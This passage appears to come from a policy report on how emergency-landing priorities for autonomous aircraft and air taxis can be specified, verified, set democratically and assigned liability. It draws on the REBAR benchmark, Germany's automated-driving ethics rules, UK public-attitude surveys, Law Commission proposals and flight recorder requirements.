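An assurance case, or safety case, is a written argument that connects each claim about a system's safety to its evidence and assumptions. It is a good way to combine a proof about the software, scenario tests of the policy and trials of the camera. A regulator can also use it to see which claims have no supporting evidence.

Fisher and colleagues stress that certification is a legal judgement, which guarantees that the law can consider a system "safe enough" but not that the system is safe. They add that current methods often assume a finite set of hazards that engineers can identify in advance and that will not change during the system's life. Even a competent company can easily miss a hazard, as Airbus did when it wrote its checklist for a double engine failure only for high altitude.

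Their monitor would check the safety case's assumptions during flight. Suppose the case for a delivery drone assumes that a school field is empty in August. If the drone's camera keeps finding a summer camp there, the drone can report that the assumption is false and stop counting the field as a landing place. Without such a check, the error might go unnoticed until there is an accident.

### Comparison with pilots and ethicists

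Checking software against pilot training standards, as Wisk does, is a good way to find missing skills, but passing a pilot's test is weaker evidence of competence for software than for a person. A flight examiner may watch a candidate handle only one or two simulated engine failures, but can infer a good deal from them because the candidate has ordinary human sense and knows without being told that a beach is likely to be busy in August.

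Software needs many more tests, but it can be tested quickly. If it makes no bad choices in 3,000 simulated emergencies, we can be 95% confident that its rate of bad choices is below one in 1,000. This holds only if the simulated emergencies resemble real ones. Someone also has to decide what counts as a bad choice, and pilots, the obvious judges, may disagree.

*A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation of Risk-Based Ethical Decision Making Models* describes an alternative advocated by Anderson and colleagues, an "ethical Turing test" that compares the machine's choice in a dilemma with an ethicist's. The test could expose a policy that no thoughtful person would defend, such as endangering a crowd to save an empty aircraft. But ethicists also disagree about whether passengers should come before people on the ground, so the result would depend on which ethicist the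 company asked.

### Ethics standards and the REBAR benchmark

Fisher and colleagues wrote in 2018 that standards for machines generally ignored autonomy, but they named two exceptions. One was BS 8611, a guide to the ethical design and use of robots from the British standards body BSI. The other was a series on ethically aligned design, numbered from P7000, that the engineering association IEEE was developing. Guides like these can make a company look for ethical problems early and write down how it dealt with them. But two companies could probably follow such a guide conscientiously and still rank passengers and people on the ground differently.

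With REBAR, Diller and colleagues try to replace general principles with scores. They start from five principles that an advisory board drew up for the US Department of Defense: a system should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. They divide these into 43 "key attributes", which are testable criteria such as detecting objects. From these they derive 121 "values-actions-behaviors" and then 135 "observables", which a computer can measure in a simulation.

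Diller and colleagues give each observable an "ethical difficulty" from 0 to 100. In their worked example, this score depends on the time of day, rain, fog and the drone's height, which affect how hard it is to see a vehicle rather than how hard it is to decide what is right. The easiest factor sets the score, which is suitably cautious because a test in thick fog still counts as easy if the drone is flying low.

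A behaviour's score can rise when the drone performs worse, because the method leaves failures out of the score. In another of their examples, a drone passes two observables, with difficulties of 30 and 80, and the behaviour they belong to scores 30, the lower of the two. In the next run, the drone fails the easier observable and the score rises to 80. A buyer who saw only the score would conclude that the drone had improved. However, a separate "confidence" figure, the share of observables passed, falls from 100% to 50%.

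Diller and colleagues tried the framework on a simulated military drone that searches for equipment and marks it. They created 215 configurations and reported on five of the 43 attributes. The drone was good at recognising objects and telling bystanders from adversaries, and it usually completed its mission. But it often marked targets close to bystanders, even in easy conditions. Diller and colleagues concluded that nobody should deploy it where bystanders are likely.

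The use was military, but the result matters for any uncrewed aircraft. The drone's software could recognise bystanders but failed to take them into account. A company that presented only its detection rates would have missed the problem. REBAR's most useful feature for a civil regulator is that it scores recognising people separately from acting on that information.

A civil version would need its own list of behaviours, such as choosing the landing site that endangers the fewest people. Diller and colleagues say that drawing up these lists is laborious and requires experts in both robotics and the field of use. They also note that a simulation can't measure everything that matters, such as whether a physical off-switch works.

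### A sample specification for emergency landing

The requirements below are for the air taxi that loses power over a city. The numbers are illustrative, and the operator would have to defend each one.

| Requirement | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| No site within reach ranks better under the operator's policy than the site the aircraft selects. | Model checking of every combination of available sites and labels, and a proof about the compiled code. | The labels may be false. |
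| The aircraft never endangers more people merely to reduce damage to itself or other property. | Scenario tests with zero to six passengers, by day and by night, and with faulty seat sensors. | Nobody may have thought of the scenario that occurs. |
| It treats a site as empty only if the chance that someone is there is below 1%, given the place and time. | Trials over real sites at several heights and in several seasons, with some people in shade or lying down. | Conditions may differ from the trials, and the usual number of visitors may have changed. |
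| If the camera's view of a site is blocked, the aircraft assumes the usual number of people for that hour. | Tests in which engineers cover, disconnect or misalign the camera. | The camera may work normally and still miss someone. |
| It always has a site selected in advance, and turns towards it within two seconds of a failure. | Timing analysis and simulated failures along every approved route. | The power may run out sooner than the battery data suggest. |

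The 1% limit requires the most testing. For sites that are occupied 90% of the time, verifying it would take a trial of about 2,700 occupied sites without a miss. An operator could avoid much of that testing by treating popular parks as occupied all summer, whatever the camera reports, but the aircraft would then have fewer places to land.

Different updates also invalidate different parts of the evidence. If the operator retrains the camera software, it has to repeat the detection trials, because a trained system's behaviour depends on its data, but the proof about choosing between labelled sites still holds. If the operator changes the ranking instead, the trials remain valid, and engineers can repeat the proof and the scenario tests on a computer. A regulator could therefore let companies revise their policies fairly often but require new flight trials whenever they change the camera software.

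## Who should set the priorities, and who answers for the outcome?

Engineers can verify an emergency-landing policy only after somebody has written it. For now, the aircraft's manufacturer or operator would usually write it, because no law gives the task to anyone else.

### Who could write the policy

The manufacturer knows the most about the aircraft. Its engineers can estimate how far it will glide and whether passengers could get out if it landed on water, and they can give every aircraft of the same model the same policy. But their expertise doesn't settle whether a passenger's life should count for more than that of a picnicker on the ground, who has no say in choosing the company's engineers.

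An operator knows its routes, so if a school starts using a field, the operator can remove that field from its list of landing sites the same day. But the operator also has a commercial reason to protect its passengers first, and if rival companies set different priorities, the safety of a driver on the road below depends on which company's aircraft is overhead.

A regulator could impose one policy on every fleet, and it can revise technical guidance fairly quickly. The CAA introduced its drone risk assessment in April 2025 and had amended it by July 2026. Parliament gave the CAA its authority over safety but has never told it whose safety comes first, so an official who put a figure on that priority would be settling a political question in a technical document.

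Parliament has a better claim to set the priorities, since voters can remove its members. But it is slow, and few members could judge a formula for comparing landing sites. Statutes are better suited to a short list of things that no aircraft may do.

The public could also take part directly. In a deliberative exercise, a group chosen to resemble the population hears from specialists and discusses the subject for days. Its members don't need to have a commercial interest in the answer, and they may raise points that engineers missed. But nobody elected them, and another group might reach a different conclusion.

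It makes sense to divide the work. Parliament would set the limits, such as a ban on endangering people to save property. After public deliberation, the regulator would decide how much weight to give passengers relative to people on the ground. It would publish its reasons and review the weighting every few years. Manufacturers and operators would supply the estimates and the lists of sites.

A mistake in the common figure, however, would affect every fleet. Separate policies would let regulators compare results, although such landings would be so rare that a useful comparison would take decades.

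### Germany's rules for automated cars

Germany has already asked a commission to set such priorities for cars. Its transport minister appointed the 14-member ethics commission in 2016, with Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional judge, as chair. It published 20 rules for automated driving in June 2017. One requires cars to accept damage to animals or property if this prevents injury to people.

Another rule covered accidents that a car cannot avoid. It "strictly prohibited" any distinction based on personal features such as age or gender, and banned offsetting victims against one another. But it allowed "general programming to reduce the number of personal injuries". Under the same rule, those who create the risks of travel "must not sacrifice non-involved parties".

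These sentences are hard to reconcile. A car that swerves away from five people towards one seems to offset victims against one another, but a program that makes every car do so would reduce injuries. The commission's answer depended largely on when a rule is adopted. If that happens before anyone knows who will be in danger, and the rule lowers every road user's risk equally, each of them has a reason to accept it. The commission acknowledged that its members did not fully agree on this point.

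The German parliament put a shorter version into law in 2021. Section 1e of the Road Traffic Act requires a driverless car to have an accident-avoidance system that accounts for the importance of whatever it might harm, with "the protection of human life" as "the highest priority". If the car must endanger one life or another, the system must apply "no further weighting on the basis of personal characteristics".

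The statute bars a company from some bad policies, such as sparing a child over a pensioner, or a parked sports car over a cyclist. It does not settle whether five lives outweigh one, because the number of people is not a personal characteristic. It also has no rule for comparing a tiny chance of death with a near-certain serious injury. Parliament left out the commission's sentence about non-involved parties, so the statute does not specify whether a car may favour its own passengers. The term personal characteristic fits age or disability much better than having a seat in the car, though someone could argue that it covers both.

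The statute's wording would therefore allow the air taxi with four passengers to land in the park, on the river or on the road. The commission's stricter rules would probably exclude the road, because landing there would save the passengers mainly by endangering drivers. They would also exclude the park if exposing picnickers to a modest risk amounts to sacrificing them.

The commission's argument about timing is weaker for aircraft. Most people are sometimes in a car and sometimes on foot, so a rule that reduces total injuries may well benefit everyone. But if an air taxi lands in the park instead of the river, a resident who never uses air taxis shares the danger and gets nothing in return.

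### Aircraft that cross borders

A German driverless car operates within an area that the authorities have approved, but an aircraft may leave the country in minutes. Under Article 8 of the Chicago Convention, a pilotless aircraft needs special permission from each state it flies over. Each state could make its own ranking a condition of that permission.

Suppose France and Germany rank emergency landing sites differently because they give different weight to the safety of people on the ground. An air taxi flying from Strasbourg to Kehl, just across the Rhine, loses power over the river. It could follow the ranking of the country it left, the country below it or the country where it will land. If the software switches rankings at the border, it may choose a new site that the aircraft is already too low to reach. It would be safer to keep one ranking for the whole flight, provided both countries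 had accepted it beforehand.

Within the EU, common aviation rules could settle the priorities. Worldwide, governments would agree most easily on what to rule out, because few would openly defend ranking victims by sex or letting someone die to save an aircraft. They would find it harder to agree on how much weight to give people on the ground.

Constitutional law may also be an obstacle. In 2006 Germany's Constitutional Court overturned a law that let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner to save people on the ground. The court held that the law treated innocent passengers as mere objects. Sending an air taxi into a river is far less drastic, since nobody intends the passengers to die and most would probably survive. Still, a rule requiring it might well face a challenge in Germany that it would not face elsewhere.

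### What surveys and the public dialogue found

The available evidence on attitudes is mostly about whom people trust, and contains little on where they think a failing aircraft should land.

*Ethics for AI in Aviation* (Berlenga, 2025) reports an EASA survey of aviation professionals whose work involved AI or was affected by it. The survey was open for three weeks and closed in January 2024 with 231 valid responses. EASA sent it to its AI community and publicised it online, so the respondents selected themselves. About four-fifths were men, and more than three-quarters had over ten years' experience.

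Respondents read eight imaginary cases and rated each from 1 to 7 for comfort, trust and acceptance. The overall average was 4.4, slightly above the midpoint, and 171 respondents found at least one case unacceptable. The case closest to an emergency averaged 4.46. In it, an AI system takes over from the pilot during a difficult approach, abandons the landing and climbs away. None of the eight cases covered whom an aircraft should protect. The answers were also 20 months old when EASA (2025) released them.

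Thinks Insight & Strategy's *Framework for Future Flight in the UK* (2024) describes a public dialogue with far fewer people and much more discussion. Its 43 participants, recruited to reflect the diversity of the UK, spent 24 hours across seven workshops on drones, air taxis and small regional aircraft. They heard from specialists and drew up 14 principles. The organisers also shared with them the findings of a shorter dialogue with 72 people, reported in Carter's *Future Flight Challenge* (2022).

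Participants wanted safety standards at least as high as those for existing aircraft, and a person to be accountable even when there is no pilot. They had little trust in government or industry. The CAA's role reassured them at first, but they later worried that the CAA would be overstretched and that its income from industry fees might bias it. They preferred independent bodies funded by a tax on the industry.

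Participants also thought that specialists should lead on technical matters such as safety, while the public should have more say over noise and flight paths. Under that division, specialists would rank the possible victims of an emergency landing, because this looks like a safety matter. Participants probably did not mean this, since the organisers gave them no detailed information on autonomous passenger flight and did not ask them to discuss it at length. Thinks Insight & Strategy recommend a further dialogue on the subject. Participants also saw the public good as something that people with different views should work out case by case, "not something that could be specified fully in advance", but an aircraft's policy has to be fully specified before it flies.

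YouGov surveyed a much larger group. Innovate UK Business Connect's *New study finds an appetite for Future Flight technologies* describes the first round, a representative sample of 3,279 UK adults in spring 2024. The University of Birmingham's *Navigating Future Flight* (2025) draws mainly on a second round the following winter. When asked what would make them feel the new aircraft were safe, 65% of respondents chose approval by a regulator such as the CAA, 48% testing by the companies, 48% oversight by independent bodies and 36% a government plan. The report found that 62% were less likely to fly in an electric aircraft with no pilot on board.

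Regulatory approval ranked highest in the survey, while the dialogue participants became less confident in the regulator as they learned more. The two results may be compatible, since the groups and questions differed. But people may answer a quick survey differently than they would after a few evenings of discussion.

### What preferences can settle

The best-known attempt to ask the public how to rank victims is the Moral Machine, an online game whose results appeared in *Nature* in 2018. Players from 233 countries and territories made about 40 million decisions about whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should kill. They tended to spare people over animals, larger groups over smaller ones and the young over the old, though the strength of these preferences varied between regions. The players were volunteers, and young men were heavily overrepresented.

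Even a perfect sample would not have shown that majority preferences should set the priorities. Germany's commission had already ruled out ranking by age, which many players favoured. If most people in a country wanted aircraft to protect the young first, an 80-year-old on the grass could still reasonably ask why their preference should count against her. Players also tended to favour people of higher social status, which hardly anyone would defend as public policy.

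People's answers also depend on where they imagine themselves. In experiments published in 2016, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan found that most participants approved of cars that would sacrifice a passenger to save several pedestrians, yet preferred to ride in cars that protected their passengers. An operator could get the answer it wanted by choosing whether to survey its customers or the people in the park. And if a city voted to send every flight over one small estate, the majority vote would not make the arrangement fair to the estate's residents.

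Designers can still use people's preferences to find considerations they have missed, such as a fear of drowning, which the number of expected deaths does not reflect. Preferences also affect who has the right to decide when several policies are defensible. An elected parliament may choose between giving people on the ground equal weight and giving them double weight, much as it chooses a speed limit. The vote gives the policy authority, and those who lose have reason to accept the result, but the policy still needs an argument in its favour and must stay within limits that protect the minority.

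### From the pilot to the operator

The Law Commission would give a remote pilot the same duties as a pilot on board. This could be unfair to someone who supervises three air taxis and learns of a battery failure after the software has turned towards the park. One respondent to the EASA survey feared that "any mistakes made by the automation would be made mine".

For passenger flights on which nobody can intervene, the Law Commission considered giving the pilot's duties to the operator, to cabin and ground crew, or to a new "flight supervisor" who could not affect the flight but would answer for matters such as pre-flight checks and safety briefings. It thought the matter was too uncertain for a formal recommendation, but it favoured broadly moving the duties to the operator, which would also be responsible for the overall safety of the flight. The operator could delegate the practical work,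 but victims and regulators would have one body to pursue.

The EASA survey offers some support for this. In one case, a digital air traffic controller working beside a human lets two aircraft get too close, but no harm results. Respondents had to choose who should be held responsible for the failure, and then who should be held accountable.

| | Responsible | Accountable |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation running the service | 34% | 39% |
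| Designer | 23% | 13% |
| Authority that approved or oversaw it | 16% | 27% |
| Manufacturer | 15% | 15% |
| Human controller | 13% | 6% |

The organisation running the service, the equivalent of an aircraft's operator, was the most common answer both times, though it never had a majority. When the question changed to accountability, fewer respondents chose the designer and more chose the authority, perhaps because they distinguished between causing a failure and having to answer for it. The case is about air traffic control, so it is only indirect evidence on aircraft. Respondents agreed far more on the need for rules, with 227 of 231 saying accountability for such systems should be regulated.

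### What compensation leaves unanswered

Injured people and bereaved families should not have to wait for agreement on any of this. Under the Montreal Convention of 1999, an airline must compensate passengers for death or injury without proof of fault, up to 151,880 special drawing rights (roughly £160,000) each. It can avoid paying more than that by proving that it was not negligent. UK law also makes the aircraft's owner, or a company that leases it long term, liable without proof of fault for harm to people and property on the ground. The Law Commission expects both systems to work for uncrewed aircraft, although some of those it consulted thought the no-fault limit for passengers might become too low.

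Strict liability works because nobody has to examine the aircraft's decision. A woman hurt in the park can receive full compensation without learning why the aircraft landed there instead of in the river. The decision may matter if a passenger claims more than the limit, because the operator would have to show that it was not negligent in flying with the policy that led to that decision.

Compensation is also a poor guide to priorities. In England, damages for a death depend largely on the financial support that dependants have lost, so killing a well-paid parent usually costs a defendant much more than killing a child. An operator that programmed its aircraft to minimise expected payouts would be ranking people by income.

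Victims may instead sue the manufacturer or designer, either for negligence or under the Consumer Protection Act 1987. That Act treats a product as defective if it is less safe than people are generally entitled to expect. A camera that cannot detect a sunbather may well be defective by this standard, but it is much less clear what people are entitled to expect of software that worked perfectly and selected the park. Claims under the Act normally expire ten years after the producer supplied the product, which could be too soon for software with a long life. The Law Commission is looking at product liability for AI and automation in a separate project that began in 2025.

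Whoever had the power to choose otherwise should have to explain the choice. If the operator wrote the ranking, the operator should have to justify it to the woman in the park. If the regulator set the weight given to people on the ground, the regulator should defend that weight, and the operator should answer only for applying it.

### Blame for an old decision

Suppose an engineer ranks parks above rivers as emergency landing sites in 2031, a manager approves the ranking, and an air taxi kills two people in a park in 2039. By then the engineer has retired and the manager works elsewhere. The Caparica court could examine what one instructor did in about two minutes, but here the events span eight years and perhaps three companies.

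It would be hard to hold anyone criminally responsible for a bad ranking of landing sites. Breaching an aviation safety requirement is an offence in the UK, under provisions that the Law Commission found unclear and wants reformed. But if no requirement specifies how to rank landing sites, a bad ranking doesn't breach one. Prosecutors would have to rely on general offences, such as negligently endangering people with an aircraft, or on manslaughter. To convict the engineer of gross negligence manslaughter, they would have to prove that the ranking created a serious and obvious risk of death when the engineer wrote it. That is difficult to prove about a general rule that may not be used for years. A company can commit corporate manslaughter, but only if the way its senior managers ran its activities was a substantial part of a gross failure.

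The legal position is simpler for outsiders. The Law Commission recommends extending the offence of hijacking to people who seize an aircraft by technological means without being on board. The extended offence would clearly cover someone who took over an air taxi and flew it into the park, but prosecutors might need a different charge for someone who secretly reversed its ranking and waited for a battery to fail.

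Some of these deaths may be nobody's fault. If the engineer and manager considered the alternatives carefully and chose a defensible policy, they are in much the same position as a pilot who makes a reasonable choice and still kills someone. Many people will find this unsatisfying, with some reason, because a company could hide carelessness behind an approved procedure.

One remedy is to require someone to readopt the policy regularly. Certified operators already have an accountable manager, who has the authority to ensure that the company funds and carries out its safety duties. The regulator could require that person to sign the ranking every year, give reasons for it and review recent incidents. A manager in 2039 could not fairly be blamed for what the engineer knew in 2031, but could reasonably be blamed for signing the ranking after three more aircraft had nearly hit people in parks.

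### What the recorder has to store

The Law Commission recommends mandatory flight data recorders for autonomous drones (Recommendation 26) and autonomous air taxis (Recommendation 27), so that investigators can prevent further accidents. Remotely piloted air taxis would have to be able to detect and record information about accidents and near accidents. None of these recommendations lists the data to store.

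A conventional recorder stores measurements such as height, speed and engine power. These would show that the air taxi turned towards the park, but not whether the software knew that the river was within reach. To reconstruct the decision, investigators would also need:

- the software version and the ranking in force, including any weight given to people on the ground;
- every site the software considered, and why it rejected the others;
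- its estimates of how many people were at each site and how likely they were to be hurt;
- the camera images, seat-sensor readings and battery data behind those estimates;
- the state of the radio link and any messages to or from a supervisor.

Most of this takes up little space. Twenty sites with ten four-byte numbers each, saved ten times a second, come to about 29 megabytes an hour. But two five-megabyte images a second would fill 36 gigabytes an hour, so a small drone might keep only the last few minutes, at about 1.2 gigabytes every two minutes. That would be enough to investigate a sudden battery failure, but perhaps not a bad decision made earlier in the flight.

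Germany requires the keeper of a driverless car to store data including its position, speed, software version and the commands it receives, particularly around accidents and near misses. The list does not include manoeuvres that the car's software evaluated and rejected. For an aircraft, those would be the most useful records, because they would help investigators see where to look for an explanation. Investigators could also rerun the same software with one fact changed, such as the number of people in the park, and see whether the aircraft still went there.

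| What the records show | Who should answer first |
|---|---|
| Another site ranked better under the policy, but the software did not choose it. | The manufacturer |
| The camera system reported an empty park when forty people were there. | The manufacturer, and the operator if it flew outside the tested conditions |
| A seat sensor was faulty and overdue for maintenance. | The operator |
| The information was right and the software followed the policy. | Whoever set the policy |

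In the last case, the recorder might show that the policy gave a death on the ground the same weight as a death on board, but not the reason for that choice. The operator would have to keep a separate, dated file of the alternatives it considered, the objections it received and the names of those who approved the policy. It should keep the file as long as any aircraft uses the policy, and long enough afterwards to cover legal claims.

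Families may struggle to get the flight recorder's data. UK law generally reserves flight recordings for safety purposes, so that people cooperate with investigators without fear of punishment, though a court can order their release if the benefits outweigh the harm to future investigations. This protection makes sense for a pilot's conduct in the cockpit, but much less for a company's ranking of landing sites, which the regulator could require the company to publish before the first flight.
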